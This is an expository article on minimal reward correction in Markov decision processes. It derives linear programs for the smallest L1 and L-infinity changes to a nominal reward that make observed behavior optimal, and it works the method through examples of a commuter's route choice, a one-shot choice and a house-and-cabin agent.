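# Minimal reward correction in Markov decision processes: inverse linear programming under the L1 and L-infinity norms

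## Markov decision processes, nominal rewards and inverse linear programming

Minimal reward correction revises a guess about what a person or agent wants. If another course of action would have earned more under the guessed rewards than the observed behavior, the correction is the smallest change to those rewards that makes the observed behavior optimal. The method combines the theory of Markov decision processes, which describe sequences of choices, with inverse linear programming, a part of operations research that finds costs under which a given decision is optimal.

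Burton and Toint (1992) introduced the subject with an example from traffic planning in *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem*. Planners assign a cost to every road and assume that drivers take the lowest-cost route, but drivers' own costs often differ from the planners' estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planners put a motorway at 20 minutes and a coast road at 25, and that a commuter who knows both takes the coast road every morning. At least one of the estimates must be wrong for her. She may hate the motorway or like the sea, but her choice shows only that, relative to the motorway, the coast road is at least 5 minutes better than the planners thought. The problem is to find the smallest change to the estimates that makes her choice optimal. The planners could add 5 minutes to the motorway, take 5 off the coast road, or divide the 5 between them, and which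 change is smallest depends on how they measure it.

The nominal reward r0(s,a) is the reward function that the planners assume before taking the behavior into account. The correction is the difference D(s,a) = r(s,a) − r0(s,a) between the corrected reward and the nominal reward.

### Markov decision processes

A finite Markov decision process has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, collects a reward r(s,a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), which depends only on the current state and action. A starting distribution μ₀ gives the probability of each first state, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The commuter's problem is an example with one state (a morning at home) and two actions (the two roads), which have rewards −20 and −25 and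 both lead to another morning at home. Operations researchers usually write such problems with costs to minimize. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, and the formulas here use rewards.

A policy π sets, for each state, the probability π(a|s) of each action. Its value function is the expected discounted sum of rewards from a state onward:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ·r(s₁,a₁) + γ²·r(s₂,a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

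With γ = 0.9, the policy "always the coast road" has value −25/(1 − 0.9) = −250, and "always the motorway" has value −200. Every finite discounted process has an optimal policy, which attains the highest possible value in every state.

The advantage of an action is what the agent gains by taking it once and following π afterwards:

A^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)·V^π(s′) − V^π(s)

For the motorway, measured against the coast-road policy, this comes to −20 + 0.9·(−250) + 250 = 5. A policy is optimal exactly when no action has a positive advantage in any state. (With the nominal reward and an arbitrary value vector V in place of r and V^π, the same expression is the residual, g(s,a), on which the derivation of the correction rests.)

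The other object that matters is the occupancy measure, the normalized discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair:

d(s,a) = (1−γ)·Σₜ γᵗ·Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1−γ makes the frequencies add up to one. Suppose the commuter alternated between the two roads, starting with the motorway. Earlier mornings weigh more, so at γ = 0.9 the motorway would get an occupancy of about 0.526 and the coast road about 0.474. A commuter who instead chose the motorway with probability 0.526 every morning would have the same occupancy measure. In general, dividing d(s,a) by the total occupancy of state s gives a policy with that occupancy measure. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (Junca and Leiva, 2025) takes this standard result from Puterman's 1994 textbook. A pair (s,a) is observed if d(s,a) > 0 under the observed behavior.

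The return of a policy, normalized in the same way, is then the weighted sum Σₛₐ d(s,a)·r(s,a). The regret is the best achievable return under the nominal reward minus the return of the observed behavior, and it is 5 for the commuter on the coast road. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) calls this quantity the suboptimality gap. It is zero if and only if the occupancy measure is optimal for the reward in question.

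### The two linear programs

A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear function under linear constraints. The search for a good policy does not look like one, since the probabilities in a policy multiply along a path. In terms of occupancy measures, though, the return is linear, and so are the conditions that d must meet:

maximize Σₛₐ d(s,a)·r(s,a)

subject to Σₐ d(s′,a) = (1−γ)·μ₀(s′) + γ·Σₛₐ P(s′|s,a)·d(s,a) for every state s′,

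and d(s,a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

The equality is a conservation rule requiring the frequency of each state to equal the share of starts there plus the discounted share of arrivals. The inequality rules out negative frequencies. Adding the equalities over all states shows that the frequencies sum to one, so the program needs no separate constraint for that.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with one variable for each constraint of the first. Here the constraints belong to states, so the dual variables form a value vector, one number V(s) per state:

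minimize (1−γ)·Σₛ μ₀(s)·V(s)

subject to V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ·Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)·V(s′) for every pair (s,a).

Each constraint requires V at a state to be at least the immediate reward of one action there plus the discounted V at the state where the action leads. Any vector that meets all the constraints is an upper bound on what the agent can earn, and the minimization finds the lowest such bound. For the commuter, the constraints reduce to V ≥ −200 (from the motorway) and V ≥ −250 (from the coast road). The smallest V that satisfies both is −200, so the objective is 0.1·(−200) = −20, the return of the better road.

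Two lines of algebra show why the programs agree. Multiply the constraint for (s,a) by d(s,a), which is not negative, and add over all pairs:

Σₛₐ d(s,a)·r(s,a) ≤ Σₛₐ d(s,a)·[V(s) − γ·Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)·V(s′)] = (1−γ)·Σₛ μ₀(s)·V(s)

The last step uses the conservation rule. So no policy earns more than the dual objective. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the optimal policy earns exactly the optimal dual value, so the constraint must hold with equality at every state-action pair that this policy visits.

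Without further assumptions, the solution V is guaranteed to equal the optimal value function only at the states that the optimal policy visits. If a state has zero starting probability and the optimal policy never reaches it, minimizing the objective does not force V(s) down to the optimal value, so V(s) may exceed it. Junca and Leiva avoid this by assuming that every state has positive starting probability. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in the survey *Inverse Optimization*, get the same effect by minimizing the unweighted sum of V(s) over all states.

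The conservation rule also shows that potential shaping preserves optimal behavior. Potential shaping takes any function F of the state and adds γ·Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)·F(s′) − F(s) to every reward r(s,a). By the same algebra as above, with F in place of V, this changes the return of every policy by the same amount, −(1−γ)·Σₛ μ₀(s)·F(s), so the ranking of policies stays the same. For the commuter, shaping means adding the same number of minutes to both roads. No amount of observed behavior can therefore distinguish a reward function from its shaped versions. They can be distinguished by comparing them with a nominal reward, because shaping changes the individual entries r(s,a) and so moves the function nearer to the nominal reward or farther away.

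### Measuring a change of reward

Two measures of distance concern us here. Each attaches to every pair a positive weight w(s,a), the price for each unit by which one changes the reward of that pair. The weighted L1 norm adds up the charges, and the weighted L-infinity norm takes the largest of them:

L1: Σₛₐ w(s,a)·|D(s,a)|

L-infinity: maxₛₐ w(s,a)·|D(s,a)|

With all weights equal to 1, the L1 norm is the total change and the L-infinity norm is the largest change. The commuter needs 5 minutes of change in all, so the L1 norm is 5 however the planners split the change between the two roads. The L-infinity norm is 5 if only one road changes and 2.5 if both change equally, so minimizing it gives the even split.

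Weights change this. Suppose the planners have timed the motorway hundreds of times and trust their figure, so they give it weight 2 and the coast road weight 1. The L1 norm now has a single solution, which takes all 5 minutes off the coast road for a total weighted change of 5. The L-infinity norm takes 5/3 of a minute off the motorway and 10/3 off the coast road, so the weighted change is 10/3 on each. Both norms change the trusted number less, but only the L1 norm leaves it unchanged. Heuberger, in *Inverse Combinatorial Optimization*, also allows separate weights for raising and lowering a number, and remarks that the distinction seldom matters much because the direction of the change is usually clear beforehand.

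Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, describe a planner who charges tolls on some roads so that drivers follow the traffic pattern that is best for the whole network. Minimizing the total of the tolls is an inverse problem under the L1 norm, and minimizing the highest toll is one under the L-infinity norm. The toll planner changes the drivers' actual costs, whereas the planner who studies the commuter only revises an estimate of the costs. Chan and colleagues call the first use design and the second estimation. The mathematics is the same, so a reader of a computed correction should keep in mind which use it was for.

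Each norm has a dual norm, which measures changes in occupancy where the original measures changes in reward. If y(s,a) is a change in the occupancy of each pair, the dual norm is the largest value that Σₛₐ D(s,a)·y(s,a) can take when D has norm 1. Working this out gives

dual of the weighted L1 norm: maxₛₐ |y(s,a)|/w(s,a)

dual of the weighted L-infinity norm: Σₛₐ |y(s,a)|/w(s,a)

so that, apart from the inverted weights, L1 and L-infinity are each other's dual. The use of this lies in the inequality that follows from the definition: Σₛₐ D(s,a)·y(s,a) is never larger than the norm of D times the dual norm of y. Let the commuter switch from the coast road to the motorway. The switch is a feasible deviation (a direction in which the observed occupancy measure can move and still be an occupancy measure), with y equal to +1 on the motorway and −1 on the coast road. It gains 5 under the nominal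 reward, so a correction has to take back at least 5 along it. With unit weights the dual norm of y is 1 in the L1 case and 2 in the L-infinity case. The correction must therefore have an L1 norm of at least 5/1 = 5 and an L-infinity norm of at least 5/2 = 2.5, which are the values found above by trying splits. With weight 2 on the motorway the same division gives 5 and 5/1.5 = 10/3.

### From earthquakes to linear programs

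Geophysicists studied inverse problems long before operations researchers did. Burton and Toint's second example is seismic tomography, the reconstruction of the earth's interior from earthquake waves. They model a geological zone as a network of cells, where the cost of a link is the time a wave takes to pass from one cell to the next. Geologists have rough estimates of these times. They also record when the waves of an actual earthquake reach stations on the surface, and if waves travel by the fastest route, these arrival times give information about the link costs. The task is to make the smallest adjustment to the estimates that makes them agree with the observed routes. Burton and Toint minimized the sum of squared adjustments, which gives a quadratic program. They called the L1 and L-infinity norms attractive and left them for later work.

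Zhang and Liu (1996) moved from paths to general linear programs. They asked how to adjust a linear program's costs as little as possible so that a known feasible solution becomes optimal, and built their method on the optimality conditions of linear programming. Zhang and Liu (1999), in *A further study on inverse linear programming problems*, added the L-infinity measure. Ahuja and Orlin (1998), in *Inverse Optimization, Part I*, had already described the problem geometrically. The cost vectors that make a given solution optimal form a polyhedron, a region with flat faces. If the estimated costs lie outside it, the inverse problem is to find the distance from the estimate to the region.

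Their paper of 2001 is the general treatment, with weights, and it has five main results. In plain words:

1. If the original problem is a linear program, then the inverse problem is a linear program too, under the L1 norm and under the L-infinity norm.
2. Three network problems have inverses of their own kind under the L1 norm with unit weights: the shortest path, the assignment problem (pair workers with jobs, one to one, at least cost) and the minimum cut (find the cheapest set of links whose removal separates a source from a destination). To make an observed route shortest, for example, one computes the truly shortest route under the estimated costs and then lowers the costs on the stretches where the observed route departs from it. With other weights the inverse becomes a minimum cost flow problem, in which one ships goods from places of supply to places of demand over links of limited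 capacity, as cheaply as possible.
3. The inverse of a minimum cost flow problem under the L1 norm is another minimum cost flow problem. With unit weights every link in it has a capacity of one unit, which makes it easier to solve than the original.
4. Under the L-infinity norm with unit weights, the inverse of a minimum cost flow problem is the search for a minimum mean cycle, the closed loop in a network with the lowest average cost per link. With other weights it is the search for the loop with the lowest ratio of total cost to total time. An old name for this is the tramp steamer problem, after a cargo ship that looks for the most profitable round trip per day at sea.
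5. Under mild conditions, if a computer can solve the original problem in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size) for every linear cost function, then it can do the same for the inverse under both norms. The proof relies on the ellipsoid algorithm, which Ahuja and Orlin did not consider practical for large problems.

The first result covers nearly all of what is needed for Markov decision processes. The program over occupancy measures is a linear program with the rewards as its objective coefficients, and the observed occupancy measure is feasible for it, so the smallest correction under either norm is again the solution of a linear program. The network results do not transfer so directly, because random transitions split the flow out of a state-action pair among several states and discounting removes part of it at every step, whereas in results 2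 to 4 all the flow sent along an arc reaches a single node.

### Where inverse reinforcement learning begins

Inverse reinforcement learning, the study in computer science of how to infer a reward from behavior, developed alongside this literature, though Chan and colleagues found little exchange between the two. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, start from optimal behavior, with no nominal reward. They first characterize the set of all reward functions for which the observed policy is optimal. This set is large and always contains the zero reward, under which all policies are equally good. To address this problem, which they call degeneracy, they propose heuristics that select the reward function that best distinguishes the observed policy from the alternatives. This selection is also a linear program, so the two fields share tools but use different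 rules for choosing a reward.

The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists margins and priors as the ways researchers choose among the rewards that fit. Minimal reward correction uses the nominal reward as the prior. Chan and colleagues, who credit Erkin and co-workers (2010) with bringing inverse optimization to Markov decision processes, formulate the problem as finding the fitting reward closest to a prior estimate in any p-norm, a family that includes L1 and L-infinity. Junca and Leiva formulate the same problem with the squared Euclidean distance.

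The commuter example shows that the two rules can give very different rewards. A rule that makes the observed policy stand out sets the rewards of the two roads as far apart as the permitted range allows, whatever the planners believed about travel times. The smallest correction changes the planners' figures by only 5 minutes, just enough to make the coast road as good as the motorway.

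## How the correction problem becomes a linear program

The commuter has one state and two actions, so one can find her smallest correction by trying different splits of the 5 minutes. This is impractical in larger processes. A reward fits the observed behavior if no policy earns more than the observed one, and a process with 20 states and 3 actions per state has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies. Linear programming duality replaces these comparisons with a value vector V and one condition per state-action pair. For a given V, one can compute the smallest correction separately for each pair, so it is enough to search over V, which has one number per state.

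### A test for optimality

Let d be the observed occupancy measure and r any reward function. The observed behavior is optimal for r exactly when some value vector V satisfies

r(s,a) + γ·Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)·V(s′) − V(s) = 0 at every observed pair,

r(s,a) + γ·Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)·V(s′) − V(s) ≤ 0 at every other pair.

V assigns a value to each state. No action in a state may be worth more than that state's value, and the actions the agent takes there must be worth exactly that value.

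This test follows from the same duality argument that links the two linear programs. The inequalities make (1−γ)·Σₛ μ₀(s)·V(s) an upper bound on the return of every policy, and the equalities at observed pairs mean that the observed behavior reaches this bound.

Conversely, if the observed behavior is optimal for r, the solution V of the dual program satisfies both conditions. By complementary slackness, a dual constraint can be loose only where the matching primal variable is zero.

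Junca and Leiva state the same test for costs. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) proves it for continuous state and action spaces and adds a version with an error tolerance. If the inequalities fail by at most ε at any pair and the sum over observed pairs is within ε of zero, the behavior falls short of the optimum by at most ε·(2−γ)/(1−γ), under the paper's convention of leaving the factor 1−γ out of returns and frequencies. This bound is 11ε at γ = 0.9 and 101ε at γ = 0.99, so a solver's rounding errors matter more when γ is close to 1.

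One can also replace the separate equalities with a single equation, Σₛₐ d(s,a)·r(s,a) = (1−γ)·Σₛ μ₀(s)·V(s), and keep the inequalities at all pairs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses this form. The two forms are equivalent because the equation makes the left-hand sides, weighted by d(s,a), sum to zero. No left-hand side is positive, so each must be zero at an observed pair. Chan and colleagues point out that the choice of form matters once an analyst allows the behavior to be only approximately optimal, because each form then lends itself to a different measure of misfit.

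Writing the condition as separate equalities instead of a single equation shows that it depends only on which frequencies d(s,a) are positive. An action that the agent takes one time in a thousand therefore imposes the same constraint on the reward as an action it takes every time, which is a problem for behavior that mixes actions.

Some reward always passes the test. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) gives a simple example that assigns 0 to the agent's own actions and −1 to all others, and passes with V = 0. Kamoutsi and colleagues prove that the rewards that pass also form a closed set, so a nearest one to r0 exists. Junca and Leiva's least-squares version of the problem lacks a solution only if the permitted costs include none that makes the expert optimal, although they write that it has no solution whenever the expert is suboptimal. Their algorithm permits all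 costs between −1 and 1, including the zero cost, for which every policy is optimal.

Methods without a nominal reward need a separate rule to exclude such trivial answers. *Inverse Optimization: Closed-form Solutions, Geometry and Goodness of Fit* (2015) fixes the scale of the cost vector, which also rules out the zero vector. Kamoutsi and colleagues require the gaps c(x,a) + γ·(expected u at the next state) − u(x), where c is the cost and u corresponds to V, to integrate to one, and prove that no constant cost satisfies this. A nominal reward makes such rules unnecessary, because one chooses the candidate nearest to r0. The zero reward remains a candidate, but it is chosen only if it is the nearest.

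### Eliminating the reward

Write the corrected reward as r0 + D. The left-hand side of the test splits into the correction and the residual,

D(s,a) + g(s,a), where g(s,a) = r0(s,a) + γ·Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)·V(s′) − V(s),

and g contains nothing unknown except V. So for a given V the test requires D(s,a) = −g(s,a) at observed pairs and D(s,a) ≤ −g(s,a) at all others.

At an observed pair there is no choice. If the residual is negative, the action is worth less than its state, and its reward has to rise by the difference. If the residual is positive, the reward has to fall. At an unobserved pair with a negative or zero residual the nominal reward already meets the condition, and the cheapest change is none. At an unobserved pair with a positive residual the reward has to fall by at least g(s,a), and the cheapest change is exactly that much. Together:

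D(s,a) = −g(s,a) at observed pairs,

D(s,a) = −max(g(s,a), 0) at all others.

Once V is fixed, the condition on each state-action pair constrains only that pair's correction D(s,a). The formula therefore makes every |D(s,a)| as small as possible at once, which minimizes any norm that never decreases when a single entry grows in absolute value. The weighted L1 and L-infinity norms and the least-squares distance all have this property, so the norm affects only the choice of V.

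For the commuter, choosing V determines how the correction is split between the two roads. With γ = 0.9, the residuals are −20 − 0.1·V for the motorway and −25 − 0.1·V for the coast road. At V = −200 they are 0 and −5, so the formula adds 5 to the coast road's reward. At V = −250 they are 5 and 0, so it subtracts 5 from the motorway's reward. At V = −225 they are 2.5 and −2.5, so the correction is split evenly. At V = −300 they are 10 and 5, so the formula lowers both rewards, for a total change of 15 when 5 would have been enough.

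The remaining problem is to choose V, and it is a linear program under both norms, since every residual is a constant plus a weighted sum of the numbers V(s). The absolute values need one standard device. For the L1 norm, give every pair an auxiliary variable t(s,a), which will equal |D(s,a)| at the solution:

minimize Σₛₐ w(s,a)·t(s,a)

subject to t(s,a) ≥ g(s,a) and t(s,a) ≥ 0 at every pair, and t(s,a) ≥ −g(s,a) at observed pairs.

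For the L-infinity norm a single variable θ takes the place of all the t(s,a):

minimize θ

subject to w(s,a)·g(s,a) ≤ θ at every pair, and −w(s,a)·g(s,a) ≤ θ at observed pairs.

A process with 100 states and 10 actions gives 1,100 unknowns in the first program and 101 in the second.

Ahuja and Orlin obtained the same formula for linear programs in general. They minimize a total cost Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ, where each variable xⱼ may have a lower and an upper limit. Each constraint has a price, and the reduced cost of a variable is its cost minus the value of what it contributes to the constraints at those prices. If the reduced cost is positive and the observed xⱼ is above its lower limit, their formula lowers cⱼ by the reduced cost. If the reduced cost is negative and the observed xⱼ is below its upper limit, the formula raises cⱼ by the absolute value of the reduced cost. Otherwise cⱼ is unchanged.

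For a Markov decision process, the variable is the frequency d(s,a), its cost is −r0(s,a), its lower limit is 0, and the prices on the conservation rule are −V(s). The reduced cost is therefore −r0(s,a) + V(s) − γ·Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)·V(s′), which equals −g(s,a). The conservation rule already keeps the frequencies from exceeding one, so they need no separate upper limit and the second case covers every pair. If an observed pair has a negative residual, its reduced cost is positive, and lowering the cost raises the reward by |g(s,a)|. If a pair has a positive residual, its reduced cost is negative, and the reward falls by g(s,a) whether or not the behavior visits the pair. If an unobserved pair has a negative residual, its reward does not change.

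Under L1 they say the formula follows from the optimal prices, but under L-infinity they claim only that some optimal solution has this form. This is because the L-infinity norm depends only on the largest weighted change, so one can often alter the smaller ones without increasing the norm. *Newton-type algorithms for inverse optimization I* (2023) contains a related lemma. Under the weighted L-infinity norm, one can replace any optimal change of costs with another optimal one that is determined by the size of the largest weighted change, the weights and the limits on the changes.

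### A one-shot choice

A small example shows that the two norms can give different corrections. An agent chooses once among four options with nominal rewards 0, 5, 4 and 1, and picks the option with reward 0. All weights are 1. Nothing follows the choice, so γ can be 0 and V is a single number. The corrected reward of the chosen option must equal V, and no other corrected reward may exceed V. The residuals are −V, 5 − V, 4 − V and 1 − V.

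For V between 1 and 4, the formula gives a correction that raises the chosen option by V and lowers two others to V. The total change is V + (5 − V) + (4 − V) = 9 − V, which decreases as V increases. For V between 4 and 5, only the top option still needs lowering, so the total is V + (5 − V) = 5. Beyond 5, no option needs lowering and the total is V. The L1 norm of the smallest correction is therefore 5, attained by raising the chosen option by any x from 4 to 5 and lowering the top option by 5 − x.

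Under the L-infinity norm, the size of the correction is the larger of V and 5 − V, which is smallest at V = 2.5, where the two are equal. The chosen option rises to 2.5, and the options at 5 and 4 both fall to 2.5. The option at 4 need not fall to exactly 2.5, because every option except the chosen one could fall by 2.5, taking this one to 1.5, and the norm would still be 2.5.

Least squares minimizes V² + (5 − V)² + (4 − V)². The minimum is at V = 3, the average of 0, 5 and 4, so all three options end at 3.

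| Option | Nominal | L1, V = 4 | L1, V = 5 | L-infinity, V = 2.5 | Least squares, V = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Top | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Last | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The option at 1 keeps its reward under all three norms, because every optimal threshold lies above it. The option at 4 keeps its reward under L1 and loses part of it under the other two. An analyst asking whether the agent dislikes that option would reach a different conclusion under each norm, even though the agent's behavior is the same.

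### The size of the smallest correction

The linear programs search over values to find the smallest correction. One can also measure the size of this correction by how much the agent could have gained under the nominal reward by acting differently.

A feasible deviation y assigns a number to each pair and meets two conditions:

Σₐ y(s′,a) = γ·Σₛₐ P(s′|s,a)·y(s,a) for every state s′,

y(s,a) ≥ 0 at every unobserved pair.

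The first is the conservation rule without the starting term, since a deviation does not alter where the agent starts. The second holds because a frequency of zero can only rise. If y meets both, then d + εy is an occupancy measure for every small enough positive ε. Conversely, the difference d′ − d between any occupancy measure and the observed one is a feasible deviation. Writing ‖·‖ for the chosen norm and ‖·‖* for its dual, the size of the smallest correction is

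min ‖D‖ = max over y ≠ 0 of [ Σₛₐ r0(s,a)·y(s,a) ] / ‖y‖*,

or zero if no feasible deviation gains anything under r0. The numerator is the nominal gain of the deviation and the denominator is its size. The proof below derives this from duality, and it holds for any norm.

One direction takes two lines. Let D be any correction that makes the observed behavior optimal. Under r0 + D no feasible deviation gains, so Σₛₐ (r0 + D)(s,a)·y(s,a) ≤ 0, and hence

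Σₛₐ r0(s,a)·y(s,a) ≤ −Σₛₐ D(s,a)·y(s,a) ≤ ‖D‖·‖y‖*.

Dividing by ‖y‖* shows that no correction can be smaller than the ratio of any deviation.

For the other direction, some deviation has to reach the bound. Let ρ be the size of the smallest correction, and suppose that it is positive. The rewards at a distance of less than ρ from r0 form a ball, which is convex, and none of them fits the behavior. The rewards that do fit also form a convex set, because the sum of two rewards that pass the test passes with the sum of their value vectors, and a positive multiple of a reward passes with the same multiple of its V. A hyperplane separates any two disjoint convex sets, so there are a vector y ≠ 0 and a constant k such that Σ r·y ≤ k for every reward r that fits and Σ r′·y ≥ k for every r′ in the ball.

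The zero reward fits, so k ≥ 0, and therefore Σ r′·y ≥ 0 for every r′ in the ball. By the definition of the dual norm, the infimum of Σ r′·y over the ball is Σ r0·y − ρ·‖y‖*. Hence Σ r0·y ≥ ρ·‖y‖*, so the ratio for y is at least ρ.

We still need to check that y is a feasible deviation. Every reward r that fits has Σ r·y ≤ 0, because its positive multiples also fit, and if the sum were positive, a large enough multiple would make it exceed k. For any function F of the state, the reward F(s) − γ·Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)·F(s′) fits with V = F, and its negative fits with V = −F. Their sums with y are both at most 0 and are negatives of each other, so both are 0. Setting F to 1 at one state and 0 at all others gives the conservation condition for that state. For any unobserved pair (s,a), the reward that is −1 there and 0 everywhere else fits with V = 0, so −y(s,a) ≤ 0, which is the second condition.

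*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* describes the set of fitting rewards as the normal cone of the set of occupancy measures at the observed point, that is, all the directions in which no occupancy measure lies further out than the observed one. The formula gives the distance from r0 to that cone. For the L1 and L-infinity norms, the formula is just linear programming duality, since Ahuja and Orlin derived the corresponding programs by taking duals of their inverse problems. In reward notation, the L1 program maximizes the nominal gain over feasible deviations that change no frequency by more than its weight w(s,a). The L-infinity program maximizes the same gain over feasible deviations for which Σₛₐ |y(s,a)|/w(s,a) equals 1. Each program constrains the size of the deviation in the dual norm.

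The formula reproduces the correction sizes found above for the one-shot choice. Moving from the chosen option to the top one gains 5. The largest change in any frequency is 1 and the absolute changes add up to 2, so the ratio is 5/1 = 5 for L1 and 5/2 = 2.5 for L-infinity. Under least squares, this deviation has size √2 and a ratio of about 3.54, less than the correction size of √(9 + 4 + 1) = √14, or about 3.74. The agent gets a higher ratio by moving two thirds of its probability to the top option and one third to the second. This gains only 14/3, but the size of the deviation falls to √14/3, so the ratio is √14. The deviation with the largest ratio is thus not always the one that gains most.

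### States that the behavior never visits

Suppose an agent lives in a house, where staying gives a reward of 1 per step. It can also move, for a reward of 0, to a cabin from which it never returns. Working in the cabin gives 0.5 per step and resting there gives 0. The discount factor is γ = 0.9, and the agent always stays in the house. Staying is worth 10 and moving is worth at most 0.9·5 = 4.5, so the behavior is optimal under the nominal reward and the smallest correction is zero.

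The agent never visits the cabin, so no pair there is observed and no equality applies. Only three inequalities constrain V(cabin). Work requires V(cabin) ≥ 5, rest requires V(cabin) ≥ 0, and the option of moving there requires 0.9·V(cabin) ≤ V(house) = 10. Any value from 5 to about 11.1 passes the test. As in the dual program, V need not equal the optimal value at a state the agent never visits. It has to be at least what the agent could earn there, and low enough that going there is no better than what the agent does.

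A stricter version of the problem requires the policy to be optimal in every state. Chan and colleagues use this version, with an equality at each state, because they assume that the analyst knows the whole policy. If the agent's policy were to rest in the cabin, their program would have to make resting there as good as working. This would take a correction of size 0.5 under the L1 norm, or 0.25 under L-infinity, even though the agent never carries out that part of the policy.

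Lazzati and colleagues compare the two requirements for processes with a fixed number of steps and an expert who never randomizes. An earlier definition by Metelli and co-workers (2021) counts a reward as compatible only if the expert's policy is optimal in every state, whereas Lazzati and colleagues require only that the policy earn the maximal return from the start. They prove that this second requirement restricts rewards only through the states that the expert reaches. In each of these states, the expert's action must be at least as good as any other, for every way the agent could later act in the unreached states while following the expert in the reached ones. In the example, the agent must not gain by moving, even if it would then act optimally in the cabin.

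That condition fails, for example, if the reward for working in the cabin is 3 instead of 0.5. The cabin then has a value of 30, so moving is worth 27 and staying is worth 10. A correction can close this gap of 17 by raising the reward for staying, lowering the reward for moving, or lowering the reward for working in the cabin. Raising the reward for staying by 1 adds 10 to the value of staying. Lowering the reward for working by 1 reduces the value of moving by 9, because work starts one step later, and lowering the reward for moving by 1 reduces that value by only 1. The smallest correction in the L1 norm therefore raises the reward for staying by 1.7 and leaves the other rewards unchanged.

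Under the L-infinity norm, the minimal correction changes all three rewards by 0.85. The reward for staying rises to 1.85, the reward for moving falls to −0.85, and the reward for working in the cabin falls to 2.15, even though the agent has never been observed there. Staying and moving are then both worth 18.5. The distance formula confirms the sizes of both corrections. An agent that moves at once has an occupancy of 0.1 on moving and 0.9 on working, so the deviation is (−1, 0.1, 0.9) and its nominal gain is −1 + 0.9·3 = 1.7. Dividing the gain by the deviation's largest absolute entry, 1, gives 1.7 for the L1 norm, and dividing it by the sum of the absolute entries, 2, gives 0.85 for the L-infinity norm.

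Such results depend on knowing where untried actions lead. The residual of moving contains P(cabin | house, move), and an agent that never moves provides no evidence about this probability. Lazzati and colleagues study the setting where the analyst has only a fixed set of recorded paths. They show that even unlimited data cannot determine the exact set of compatible rewards unless the recordings cover every state and action. They propose estimating the largest learnable set inside the true set and the smallest learnable set that contains it. The correction problem has to take the transition probabilities as given, so if the analyst is wrong about where an action leads, the error will appear in the smallest correction as a change to the agent's rewards.

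## The smallest total change: corrections under the L1 norm

Under the L1 norm, the variables of the linear program for the smallest total correction are the value vector V and a number t(s,a) for each state-action pair, which equals |D(s,a)| at the solution. An observed pair has the constraints t ≥ g and t ≥ −g, which together imply t ≥ 0, and an unobserved pair has the constraints t ≥ g and t ≥ 0. With n states and m state-action pairs, the program has n + m variables and 2m constraints, or 2,000 constraints for a process with 100 states and 10 actions. A solver returns a correction, but the dual program is needed to see why some rewards change and others do not.

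### A deviation with a limit at every pair

Let y be a feasible deviation that stays within limits set by the weights:

−w(s,a) ≤ y(s,a) ≤ w(s,a) at observed pairs,

0 ≤ y(s,a) ≤ w(s,a) at all other pairs.

Every such y gives a lower bound on the cost of a correction. At an observed pair t is at least |g| and w is at least |y|, so w·t ≥ y·g. At an unobserved pair w ≥ y and t ≥ 0 give w·t ≥ y·t, and y ≥ 0 and t ≥ g give y·t ≥ y·g. Adding over all pairs,

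Σₛₐ w(s,a)·t(s,a) ≥ Σₛₐ y(s,a)·g(s,a) = Σₛₐ y(s,a)·r0(s,a).

The last step holds because the coefficient of V(s′) in the middle sum, γ·Σₛₐ P(s′|s,a)·y(s,a) − Σₐ y(s′,a), is zero by conservation. By the duality theorem, the best of these bounds is exact, so the smallest total change equals the largest nominal gain of any deviation within the limits. This is the L1 case of the distance formula.

The dual problem is to reroute visits from the pairs that the agent uses to wherever the process allows, changing each pair by at most w(s,a) units, so as to increase the nominal reward as much as possible. The observed frequencies only determine which pairs may lose visits. A pair that the agent visits with frequency 0.01 can still lose a full unit if its weight is 1, so d + y need not be an occupancy measure, although d + εy is one for small ε.

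### Changes fall at bottlenecks

At an optimal correction and an optimal deviation the two totals agree. Since w·t ≥ y·g holds pair by pair, it must then hold with equality at every pair. This is complementary slackness, which *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs* (2025) traces to George Dantzig's work in the late 1940s. Where the reward changes, t is positive, and the equality leaves one possibility in each case:

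- The reward of an observed pair rises (g < 0) only if y = −w there.
- The reward of an observed pair falls (g > 0) only if y = w there.
- The reward of an unobserved pair falls (g > 0) only if y = w there.

A reward therefore changes only where the deviation has reached its limit. It rises where the deviation removes as many visits as allowed and falls where the deviation adds as many as allowed. A deviation can also reach a limit at a pair whose reward stays the same. The rule holds for every optimal correction and every optimal deviation, so if one optimal deviation is strictly within its limits at some pair, no optimal correction changes the reward of that pair.

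In the house and cabin example, when the reward for working in the cabin is 3, moving out gains 1.7 for each unit of occupancy taken from staying. That unit adds only 0.1 to the occupancy of moving and 0.9 to that of working. With unit weights, staying is therefore the first pair to reach its limit, so the smallest correction under the L1 norm raises the reward for staying and changes no other.

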